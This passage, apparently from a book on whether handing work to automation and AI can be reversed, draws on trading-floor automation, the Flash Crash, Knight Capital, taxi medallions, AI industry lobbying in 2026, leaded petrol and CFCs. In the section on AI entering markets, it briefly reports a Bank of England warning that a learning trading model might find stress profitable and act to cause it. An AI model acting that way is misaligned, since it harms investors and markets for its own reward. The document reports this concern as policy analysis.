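| Average time to execute a small order on the NYSE | 10.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Trades per day, all markets | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
| Average trade, in shares | 724 | 268 |

Investors could still take as long as they liked to decide what to own, and brokers on the floor still handled some large orders. But traders who quoted prices by hand all day now found it very hard to compete.

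Most of the remaining futures pits in Chicago and New York closed in July 2015 (Zillman and Burdette, Fortune, 2015). No regulator had banned them, but by then CME Group's pits handled only about 1% of its futures trading. MacKenzie adds that Chicago automated in bursts, usually in response to an outside threat, and that a very different design for electronic trading failed for accidental reasons. Competition was a real pressure, but it did not determine every detail of what replaced the pits.

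### Why one firm cannot go back alone

A market maker is a firm that offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference. Its main risk is quoting an out-of-date price. If S&P 500 futures rise in Chicago, a fund in New York that holds the same 500 stocks should rise a moment later. A market maker that has not yet raised its selling price is offering shares in the fund too cheaply, and faster firms will buy them before it can react.

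Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, measured how long such gaps lasted between these two markets. The typical gap lasted about 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and about 7 in 2011. Competition usually reduces profits, but here it only shortened the gaps, and the profit from each one did not fall. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and New York that cut the round trip by roughly three milliseconds. A person needs around 200 milliseconds to react to a signal on a screen, so people were too slow for the typical gap even in 2005.

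Suppose ten equally fast firms watch the same market, and an out-of-date price is worth £100 to whoever reaches it first. One of the ten is the market maker, which tries to cancel its price while the other nine try to trade on it. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the market maker loses the race nine times in ten and loses an average of £90 per race. It could instead have earned an average of £10 by racing to trade on another firm's out-of-date price. It will therefore quote prices only if ordinary customers pay it £100 per race through a wider gap between its buying and selling prices.

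If a firm goes back to human traders, it loses every race, and each loss costs it £100. It can't charge customers more than its rivals do, so it only breaks even before wages, while each fast firm makes £10 per race towards the cost of its equipment. Going back doesn't help customers either. If eight of the ten fast firms gave up racing, the other two would still race each other, and customers would still pay £100. The firms could all agree to slow down, but the first to break the agreement would win every race, like the translator in Hila's example who stops checking.

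The cost to investors was hard to measure because ordinary market data omit the traders who lose a race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill's *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (2021) used nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from autumn 2015, which included failed attempts to trade or cancel. Each of Britain's hundred largest shares had about one race a minute. The winner's margin was most often 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), and six firms won 82% of the races. The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up 22% of trading volume in those shares.

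Together the races cost about £4 for every £100,000 traded. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending them would cut investors' trading costs by 17%, and that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets. They extrapolated the worldwide figure from nine weeks of trading on one exchange more than ten years ago. They also judge that the move from people to electronic markets has, on the whole, made trading cheaper. An investor who went back to the trading floor would escape the races but probably pay more overall.

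### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m., with traders nervous, an American fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Traders whom MacKenzie interviewed believed the seller was Waddell & Reed, of Kansas City. The company had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official account of what followed, by the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC.

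High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very quickly and hold little for long, at first bought many of the contracts. They soon tried to sell them, often to each other, which raised the trading volume. The fund's program sold faster as volume rose. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell 1,800 in the next. If firms passed the same contracts around until volume reached 100,000, it would sell 9,000, even though no new buyer had arrived. According to the official report, in one 14-second stretch near the bottom, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

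By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1% in thirteen minutes, and buyers' standing orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and began to rise.

Individual shares were still falling. Many firms' programs had reached their risk limits, or staff had switched them off, and in some shares the only orders left were placeholders that nobody had expected to trade. Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent, and Sotheby's jumped from $34 to $99,999.99. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at least 60% away from the shares' 2:40 prices. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

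Some firms tried to go back to trading by hand that afternoon. According to the official report, as summarised in the trade publication FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they could cover only some of their usual shares because volume had risen almost tenfold. They still had people who knew how to trade, but too few for a market that had grown around programs. The fund company had made a sale of this size before, using both manual orders and more cautious programs. That time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about twenty minutes on 6 May.

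The cause is still in dispute. Waddell & Reed objected that its trades were only about 1% of the day's volume, as FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported, and more than half of its sale came after the five-second pause, when the price was recovering. Neither point fully clears the company, because even a small part of a day's trading can be hard for the market to absorb in the few minutes when buyers are scarce.

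Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. When a price was about to move, their programs bought or sold the last contracts available at the old price, ahead of slower traders. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with helping to cause the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders, but economists doubt that he contributed much to the crash. Everyone could see the harm within minutes, but officials took almost five months to publish an explanation. Their 2010 report did not mention Sarao, and they took another four and a half years to name him.

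### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. Its failure involved one company's software, and the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the sequence of events in detail.

From 27 July, Knight's technicians installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but they missed the eighth. The new code reused a software switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 without deleting it. The function had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it filled the customer's order. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg.

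At 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending staff emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened, seven servers worked properly. The eighth turned on Power Peg, which no longer had a counter and so kept sending orders after the original ones were filled. Senior staff saw a huge holding build up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could stop the orders. They could not tell where the holding came from, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect from the market. Its technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading.

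They then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Power Peg started on those as well.

Knight stopped the orders about 45 minutes after the market opened. By then it had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, buying about $3.5 billion of some shares and selling $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million. Outside investors rescued it within days, and it merged with a rival the following year.

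A fallback can stop working, even if no one changes it, when people change the conditions it depends on. Going back to the previous version was sensible to try because that version had worked a week earlier, but it had worked only because no orders then used the old switch. The benefits office's old procedures would have a similar problem, because they allowed eight weeks for a decision that the law now requires in three days.

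Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC (2013). It was the first case under a rule on brokers' access to markets, which the SEC had adopted in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash. Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied with the rule. In October 2011, it had also lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on leftover test data. Knight fixed that fault but did not check whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. Lindblom recommended prompt, small corrections of this kind, but this one left the larger weakness in place.

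### Circuit breakers and price bands

On the whole, the curbs that followed the Flash Crash support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, that institutions adapt. Within six weeks, regulators introduced circuit breakers for individual shares, which stopped trading for five minutes after a sudden 10% move. By the end of the year they banned the placeholder orders.

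In 2013 exchanges began to replace the first circuit breakers with price bands. Most large shares cannot trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes, so a share that had averaged $40 could not trade below $38. If the price stays at the edge of the band for fifteen seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. The entire market now stops for fifteen minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again if it falls 13%. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

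These measures faced a hard test on 24 August 2015, when price bands caused 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds. Some halts made the disruption worse because traders could not work out what a fund was worth while the shares it held were not trading. The market-wide circuit breakers worked more smoothly in March 2020, when they stopped trading four times in eight trading days.

A circuit breaker stops the programs and then lets them start again. The five-second pause in 2010 was far too short for people to take over. A fifteen-minute pause gives staff time to look for an error, telephone each other and decide whether to switch a program back on. That is a real gain in human control, but nobody expects staff to do the trading themselves. After the official report on the Flash Crash, WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* commented that, without floor specialists as a last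 resort, the industry would have to get used to circuit breakers tripping.

Specialists were not obviously safer than automated trading. On 19 October 1987, when people still carried out most trades, the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%, its largest one-day percentage fall. Computer-driven selling contributed, but some human dealers stopped answering their telephones. The crash prompted the first market-wide circuit breakers. A well-designed pause in an automated market may protect investors better than a return to floor trading would.

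### Slowing the whole market

Even if no firm can slow down alone, an exchange could slow all of them at once. Budish, Cramton and Shim propose batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then executes them together at a single price. A firm that is five microseconds faster than its rivals would benefit from its speed only if news arrived in the last five microseconds of a batch, and the chance of that is 1 in 20,000. If the news arrived earlier, all the fast firms would get their orders into the same batch and compete on price, and the market maker would have time to correct its own price.

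Most large exchanges have not adopted the idea, and Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, offer an explanation. American stock exchanges earn only about $0.0001 per share from each side of a trade. They earn much more by selling speed, as fast data and space for customers' computers next to their own. These sales brought in roughly $675 million to $790 million in 2015 and, on their estimate, $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion in 2022.

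In Budish and colleagues' model, an exchange that switched to batch auctions alone would win customers and could charge them for the improvement. Its rivals would then copy it, fees would fall back to almost nothing, and no exchange could sell speed, so they all prefer to leave things as they are. The better design would not fail for lack of users, as a new keyboard layout might, because American rules make it easy for traders to look for the best price on every exchange. Budish and colleagues therefore think regulators might only need to give a modest push, such as temporarily stopping rivals from copying the first exchange to switch.

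Taiwan's stock exchange traded in batches for years, most recently one every five seconds, which is slow enough for a person to take part. On 23 March 2020 it changed to continuous trading, partly to match practice elsewhere. The earlier system is good evidence that a large modern stock market can run in batches. The change is weaker evidence that batches work badly, because it came during the pandemic's market turmoil. Still, the exchange switched to the system most others use, even though it already had the slower one and, as Taiwan's one main exchange, could have kept it.

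Other exchanges have tried deliberate delays. IEX, which became an American stock exchange in 2016, sends orders through 38 miles of coiled cable to slow them by 350 microseconds. The delay gives IEX time to update some customers' prices before faster firms can trade on old ones. IEX has attracted only a few per cent of American share trading. The NYSE's smaller sister exchange copied the delay in 2017 and dropped it two years later. In 2020 the SEC rejected a plan by another exchange group, Cboe, to delay only those orders that traded against existing prices, because Cboe had not shown that this would be fair to the traders it slowed.

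These reforms could save investors money, but they would not bring human traders back. IEX's delay is less than one five-hundredth of a person's reaction time, and even a tenth of a second is about half of it. An exchange could give people time to think by running one batch a minute. But prices would then be up to a minute old, and traders who disliked that might move to another country's market, as they once left London's trading floor for electronic trading.

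### The floor closes, and AI arrives

On the day Taiwan changed its system, the NYSE closed its trading floor because of COVID-19, while electronic trading continued. In *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch compared shares that had lost their floor traders with similar shares that had never depended on them. The gap between buying and selling prices widened in the first group, and pricing errors grew. The researchers suggest that people who meet in person pass on useful information that algorithms lack.

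So human traders were still contributing something more than thirteen years after the NYSE automated, and the exchange began to reopen the floor in May 2020. But programs had taken over from the floor traders overnight, with some loss of quality, whereas in 2010 people could take over only part of the programs' work. In Chicago, most of the pits that closed in March 2020 never reopened. CME Group kept one for options on interest-rate futures, where a single deal can have many parts and traders still find it useful to negotiate.

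Firms are now adding AI to markets that are already automated. A conventional program follows rules that someone wrote, such as selling at 9% of trading volume, while a system that learns may develop a strategy that nobody at the firm has described. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that firms using similar models could take similar positions and all sell at once in a crisis. It also raised the possibility that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that make stress more likely.

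Such systems were not yet common in 2024. In a survey that year by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, firms reported that 55% of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making but only 2% were fully autonomous. The survey covered banks and insurers as well as trading firms, and AI has improved a great deal since then. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, drew attention to financial firms' dependence on a few AI suppliers. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British regulators for waiting to see what happened, and called for AI-specific stress tests.

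Stress tests, like circuit breakers and batch auctions, could make automated trading safer, but they wouldn't show whether firms could stop using it. A regulator would need a different test for that, such as having a firm serve its customers for a week with its models switched off. A kill switch would have prevented most of Knight's $460 million loss, but other firms' programs would have kept trading, and Knight would have needed to fix its own and reconnect.

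Exchanges could probably find enough people to trade by hand again. Suppose one person could complete a trade every ten seconds throughout a trading day of six and a half hours, or 2,340 trades. At the average trade size of 2005, the 5.9 billion NYSE-listed shares that changed hands on a typical day in 2009 would have kept about 3,500 people busy. Even with a generous allowance for breaks, paperwork and bad days, that is far fewer than the 50,000 who once worked around Chicago's pits. But regulators would also have to make every firm stop automated trading at the same time, keep trading from moving abroad, and persuade investors to pay more for a slower service. They have had no reason to try, because each failure so far has had a cheaper remedy that left the programs running.

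## Entrenched beneficiaries: taxi licences and the AI industry

Fast trading firms, and the exchanges that sell them speed, would lose money if regulators slowed the whole market, so they have a reason to resist. But people may also defend an arrangement that no longer makes them unusually well off. The American economist Gordon Tullock explained why in *The Transitional Gains Trap* (1975). When a government grants an industry a privilege, existing owners make a large gain. The price of entry then rises to reflect the privilege, so later owners earn only a normal return on what they paid. They would still lose heavily if the government withdrew the privilege.

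Suppose a city limits the number of taxis, and the shortage adds $50,000 a year to what each licence earns. Investors who want a 5% return will pay up to $1 million for a licence. Someone who got one for almost nothing when the limit began can sell it at that price. The buyer then earns 5%, about what they could have earned elsewhere. If the city later lifts the limit, the licence becomes worthless, and a buyer who borrowed $800,000 still owes $800,000. The person who profited from years of passengers overpaying may have left the trade long before.

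### New York's taxi medallions

Taxi licences were Tullock's main example, according to the Independent Institute's *Freedom, Fairness, and the Transitional Gains Trap*. New York limited the number of its cabs in 1937. Each cab had to carry a medallion, a metal plate on the bonnet, and eighty years later there were still only about 13,000 of them.

| Year | Approximate price of a medallion |
|---|---|
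| 1937 | $10 |
| 1975 | $45,000 |
| 2002 | $200,000 |
| 2013 | $1.26 million |
| 2021 | $100,000 |

The 2013 price comes from the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, which also reports that medallions had gained more than 2,700% since 1975, while the Dow Jones share index returned 1,675%. Owners who bought in 1975 therefore did much better than Tullock's theory predicts, probably because they had not foreseen how scarce cabs would become. The last buyers did much worse. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the price rose fivefold after 2002 while drivers' incomes barely changed. By then, buyers were paying in the hope of reselling at a higher price. The newspaper also reported that lenders had encouraged drivers to take out loans they could not afford.

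Mancur Olson, another American economist, explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why such a limit can last even though it hurts far more people than it helps. Suppose the limit costs each of eight million New Yorkers $30 a year in higher fares and longer waits. That is $240 million in total, or about $18,000 for each medallion. An owner will go to meetings and give to campaigns to protect $18,000 a year, but a passenger won't do much to save $30, and would benefit from a successful protest without joining it. Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) similarly described how fairly small groups, such as an industry or an occupation, obtain rules that favour them. New York's government also had a stake in the limit, since it had raised more than $855 million by selling medallions and taxing private sales, according to the Times.

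The economist John Kay (2004), in *nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, judged that New York could no longer deregulate its cabs, because deregulation would wipe out the savings of drivers who owned their medallions. He thought phasing out the limit on medallions was no better, since nobody would buy an asset that was certain to lose value. He called the harm from such licensing schemes "irreversible".

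Uber started in New York seven years later. The limit covered only cabs hailed in the street. Cars booked in advance needed a different licence, which the city issued without limit, and a phone app made booking almost as quick as hailing. In 2015 the mayor proposed restricting Uber's growth but gave up after the company campaigned against him. By 2018 about 80,000 cars worked for Uber and similar services. New entrants had made the privilege nearly worthless without anyone repealing it. Fares fell to roughly where they would have been without the limit, according to The Troy Messenger's *The unintended consequences of Uber*.

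Kay correctly predicted who would suffer, though the arrangement did not last as he had expected. Living Economics notes that lenders foreclosed on many owners as medallions became worth less than the loans on them. Hundreds of owners went bankrupt, and several drivers, including some who owned medallions, died by suicide in 2018. Many of the remaining owners still owed more than $500,000. In November 2021, after drivers held a fifteen-day hunger strike outside City Hall, the city and the largest lender agreed to cut each qualifying loan to $200,000. The city paid $30,000 of that and guaranteed the rest.

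Reform can sometimes break the trap too. Kay praised a plan in Dublin to give new licences to established operators, who could sell them to newcomers to recover some of their losses, but an Irish court had blocked that plan in 2000. The government then opened the trade to any qualified driver, and within two years Ireland had about three times as many taxis. The government later offered earlier licence holders hardship payments of up to €15,000, much less than many had paid for a licence.

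The New York case offers only limited hope for reversing delegation to AI. A cheaper rival could ruin today's AI companies as Uber ruined medallion owners, but their customers would probably move to the rival's AI, just as passengers moved from one kind of car to another. The city also limited new licences for app-based cars in 2018, which may have started to create another group of owners who benefit from keeping licences scarce.

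### A reform that voters reject but would have kept

*Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) describes how a good reform can fail even without lobbying, because people cannot tell beforehand whether they will benefit.

Suppose 100 people vote on a reform. Forty are sure to gain 5 each. Among the other 60, 20 will gain 5 and 40 will lose 4, but nobody knows which. Each of the 60 therefore expects (20 × 5 − 40 × 4) / 60 = −1 and votes no, so the reform fails by 60 to 40, even though nobody is irrational or especially afraid of risk. It would have left 60 people better off, with a net gain of 300 − 160 = 140. If someone had imposed it, the 60 winners would have voted to keep it.

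Fernandez and Rodrik were writing about trade reform. In Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s, authoritarian governments opened up trade against the wishes of business owners, who later became the reforms' firmest defenders. Uncertainty can also lead voters to accept a bad reform, but they can repeal it once they find out how they fare. If they reject a good one, they never learn what they missed, so uncertainty favours the status quo over time.

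A promise to compensate the losers could change the vote. If the 60 winners shared the losers' total loss of 160, each would pay about 2.7 and keep about 2.3. The 60 uncertain voters would then expect to gain about 0.8 each, and everyone would vote yes. But the uncertain voters would have to believe the promise, even though the winners would be a majority once the reform passed and could vote to stop paying.

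The economist Antonio Ciccone replied in a comment, also called *Resistance to Reform* (2004), that even a reform most people would have rejected had they known its effects can survive, because people adapt to it. Suppose 45 of 100 workers gain 3 each when their industry adopts AI, and the other 55 lose 2 each. Ten of the 55 can retrain at a cost of 4 and then gain 3 instead of losing 2. They end up at −1, which is better than −2 but worse than if the industry had never adopted AI. If the workers later vote on withdrawing AI, these ten have already spent the 4 and would lose the 3, so they side with the 45 winners and AI survives by 55 votes to 45.

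The order of events therefore matters for gradual delegation. A public vote on letting AI into offices might have failed because too few people could tell how they would fare, but nobody held one, and employers adopted AI one task at a time. If voters are ever asked whether to withdraw it, AI will be the status quo, and the same uncertainty will favour keeping it. For example, a caseworker who has retrained to audit the benefits office's software can't be sure of getting a better job if the office stops using it.

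### Who would lose if people stopped using AI

Owners of AI companies and the firms that sell to them have the most to lose from a reversal. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) lists the developers, their venture capital backers, companies such as Palantir that build AI into their customers' systems, and Nvidia, which became the world's most valuable company by making AI chips.

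Late shareholders in AI companies resemble taxi medallion buyers, although no government limits the number of AI companies. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Early investors had already made their gain, but the new shareholders paid a price that assumes people will use much more AI, and they would lose money if use stayed at today's rate.

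Many people with pensions also have a stake in the AI industry that they didn't choose. At the end of 2025, seven large technology companies made up about a third of the S&P 500, the index that many American retirement funds follow. If those companies lost half their value, a fund that held only the index would lose about 17%. By contrast, a taxi medallion bought in 2013, often with borrowed money, had lost more than 90% of its value by 2021. Most savers also own other assets, and much of what the seven companies earn doesn't depend on AI. Each saver may therefore resist a withdrawal from AI less strongly than a medallion owner would have, but there are many millions of savers.

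*Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reported that technology shares fell sharply after the American midterm elections of November 2026 because investors feared that the Democrats' victory would slow the building of data centres. Goldman Sachs had warned investors to expect temporary bans affecting about 45% of planned American capacity, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026). A government that proposed to reduce the use of AI, and not just the building of data centres, would probably face a larger fall, and would have to defend it to people close to retirement.

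Employers that cut staff are exposed differently, because they have already made redundancy payments and promised the savings to someone, as the benefits office's treasury did. Governments can also come to rely on the industry for growth. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, writes that the Trump administration has bet its economic platform on AI and so tied Republicans in Congress to it. The protests over retired models suggest that some ordinary users would object too.

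### What the industry's money bought in 2026

If small groups with a lot at stake usually win, the AI industry should have done well in the 2026 midterms. AI companies and wealthy individuals had given more than $180 million to political groups by September, according to Campaign Legal Center. Much of the money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

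The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Its main donors are the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave another $25 million. Anthropic backs a rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. WYSU (2026) quotes the researcher Molly White saying that the conflict "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Two smaller groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, campaigned against candidates they saw as too friendly to the industry.

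*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $27.9 million spent on the industry's side by 6 November and $44.4 million by groups that favour regulation. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 seats.

| Group | Results in the general election |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lost in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina; won safe seats and one closer race in Florida |
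| Public First | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Tomorrow Together | All six candidates it opposed lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | All five candidates it opposed lost |

The most the AI industry spent on a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future, an AI super PAC, ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

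These results were probably less bad for the industry than they look. Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House, and Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from the swing between parties. All three Leading the Future candidates who lost were Republicans, and the candidate it backed in the closer Florida race was a Democrat. The two smaller groups opposed ten people, counting once the Ohio senator they both targeted, and nine were Republicans. Party alone would have predicted nearly every result. In a poll cited in *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more named corruption, the cost of living and other issues.

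The pro-safety side also lost when the two networks opposed each other. In the Florida race, Public First spent about $857,000 on the Republican, more than three times what Leading the Future spent on the winner. In a New York Democratic primary, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had co-written a state law on AI safety, and Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) say the result was hardly a win for Leading the Future.

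The industry lost 40 of 41 local votes on data centres. These votes are better evidence of what people thought of the industry, because they were directly about it and no party's name was on the ballot.

Someone who believes the industry has captured politics could reply that winning close races was never the main aim. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Money spent on a safe seat can still earn the legislator's goodwill. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, uses safe races to look powerful. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White argues that much of Fairshake's influence comes from legislators' fear of it.

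The advertisements did not always have much to do with AI either. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised a Democrat for fighting President Trump's movement and another that called a Republican a "MAGA warrior". Campaign Legal Center argues that the industry's earlier donations to Trump had already brought it influence over policy. The industry could also spend far more next time, since $180 million is less than 0.02% of the roughly $1 trillion at which investors valued OpenAI alone.

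Simple capture does not easily explain why the industry's opponents organised so well. Olson's theory predicts that the many people with a little at stake will leave the work to others. But teachers' unions, Democratic donors and AI companies' own employees paid for campaigns, and the groups that favoured regulation outspent the industry's side. Brockman withdrew a further $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected, according to Hashim and Irwin. Leading the Future even gave $200,000 of support to a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less and thinks a strong AI law is now much more likely.

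The midterms therefore count against the claim that the AI industry can buy the rules it wants, but they are weaker evidence about whether a government could withdraw AI. Anthropic profits when people use more AI, and Public First campaigns for safeguards on AI systems rather than for fewer systems. A town that votes against a data centre can keep using AI that runs elsewhere, and its residents give up little beyond some local jobs and tax revenue. But a vote to take AI out of their workplaces could cost them part of their pensions, and medallion owners fought for decades to avoid that kind of loss.

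## Entrenched arrangements that were undone

No country now sells leaded petrol for cars, although its makers had as much to lose from reform as New York's taxi medallion owners and defended their product for about as long. Countries have also stopped using a family of industrial chemicals, and Britain has left the European Union, although both arrangements once looked permanent.

### Leaded petrol

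In 1921 chemists at General Motors discovered that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel burns at the wrong moment and wastes power. Ethanol also worked, but engines needed far more of it and nobody could patent it. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, and by the 1970s almost all the world's petrol contained lead, according to Chemistry World.

People had some warning about leaded petrol in the 1920s, although Rob De Jong of the United Nations Environment Programme, who has called it wrong from the beginning, has said they may not have realised this then. In 1924 five workers died and dozens went to hospital after making the additive at a Standard Oil refinery. Several American cities and states banned leaded petrol, and its manufacturer suspended sales in 1925. A government committee then examined about 250 drivers and garage workers, found no clear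 cases of poisoning, and saw no good grounds for a ban. Sales resumed in 1926. The committee had asked the government to keep studying the question, but the industry paid for most of the research for the next forty years.

The geochemist Clair Patterson broke that near-monopoly by accident. He was measuring lead in rocks to work out the age of the Earth, and contamination kept spoiling his samples. In 1965 he argued that ordinary Americans carried about a hundred times the natural amount of lead in their bodies.

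The American phase-down of leaded petrol began largely because lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers adopted after Congress ordered deep cuts in exhaust emissions in 1970. From 1974 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore made larger petrol stations offer unleaded fuel. General Motors, which had sold its share of the lead business in 1962, now needed unleaded petrol for its cars. Drivers didn't have to convert their old cars, because they switched to unleaded fuel when they bought new ones.

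The EPA also cut the lead allowed in the remaining leaded petrol, and let refineries that moved quickly sell their unused allowance to slower ones. In 1985 it estimated that its toughest limit would cost refiners about $600 million the following year and bring benefits of nearly $8 billion. Most of the benefits came from lower blood pressure in adults, the least certain part of the estimate. Without that part, the benefits were still about three times the cost, and almost half of those remaining benefits were savings on car maintenance. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996.

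Other countries took longer to stop using leaded gasoline. Smithsonian magazine's *Leaded Gasoline Use in Vehicles Has Now Officially Ended Worldwide* reports that 117 countries still used it less than twenty years before its use ended worldwide. UNEP began a campaign against it in 2002, and most of Africa had stopped using it by 2006, according to Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline*. In 2010, Innospec, a manufacturer of the lead additive, pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying the additive. Algeria used up the last stocks of leaded gasoline in July 2021.

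Refiners replaced the lead by processing crude oil more intensively and by adding other chemicals. One of these, MTBE, leaked from storage tanks into American drinking water, and several states later banned it too. Many light aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990, but lower exposure could not repair the harm to people who had grown up with higher levels. *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points. Lead from old exhaust also remains in the soil beside busy roads.

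### Chemicals that destroy ozone

Thomas Midgley, who led the work on leaded petrol, also helped invent the first chlorofluorocarbon (CFC) refrigerant in 1928. Early refrigerators used poisonous or flammable gases that sometimes killed people when they leaked. CFCs were safer because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. Manufacturers later put them in aerosol cans and insulating foam, and used them to clean electronics.

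In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs were too stable to break down near the ground. Instead, CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, each of which can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer blocks much of the radiation that causes skin cancer.

American shoppers began to avoid aerosol cans, and the United States banned CFCs in most of them in 1978. But other uses of CFCs kept growing. Du Pont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely gave up around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely.

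In May 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. They had measured it from the ground with an instrument designed in the 1920s. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had flagged them as possible errors, and the scientists checking them had not yet published.

Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had settled whether CFCs caused the ozone hole. The first version only required countries to halve production by the end of the century. As the evidence improved, governments tightened the treaty, and rich countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

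Du Pont endorsed international limits on CFCs in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making them. Its critics said it was acting out of commercial self-interest, which is probably part of the truth. An American ban would have shifted sales to foreign rivals, while a worldwide limit would create a market for more expensive substitutes that Du Pont could expect to be one of the few companies able to make.

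The treaty also banned trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Staying out did little harm when few countries had joined, but each new member left outsiders with fewer customers and suppliers. The same process traps people on a popular technology, but here it pushed countries to give one up. Developing countries got ten more years to switch, and richer countries paid into a fund to help them with the cost.

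A 1997 study for the Canadian government put the treaty's worldwide cost at $235 billion between 1987 and 2060, and its benefits at $459 billion, not counting effects on health. The EPA calculated that cutting CFCs would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits even if no other country joined. The world's largest economy therefore stood to gain by acting alone, whereas a trading firm that slows down alone loses to its rivals.

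The first substitutes for CFCs did less damage to ozone. Their successors did none but were powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to cut those too. Air measurements later revealed a breach of the treaty, so its members did not have to rely on producers' own reports to detect it. In 2018, Montzka and colleagues reported that the air contained more of one banned CFC than official production figures could explain. Researchers traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions fell soon afterwards.

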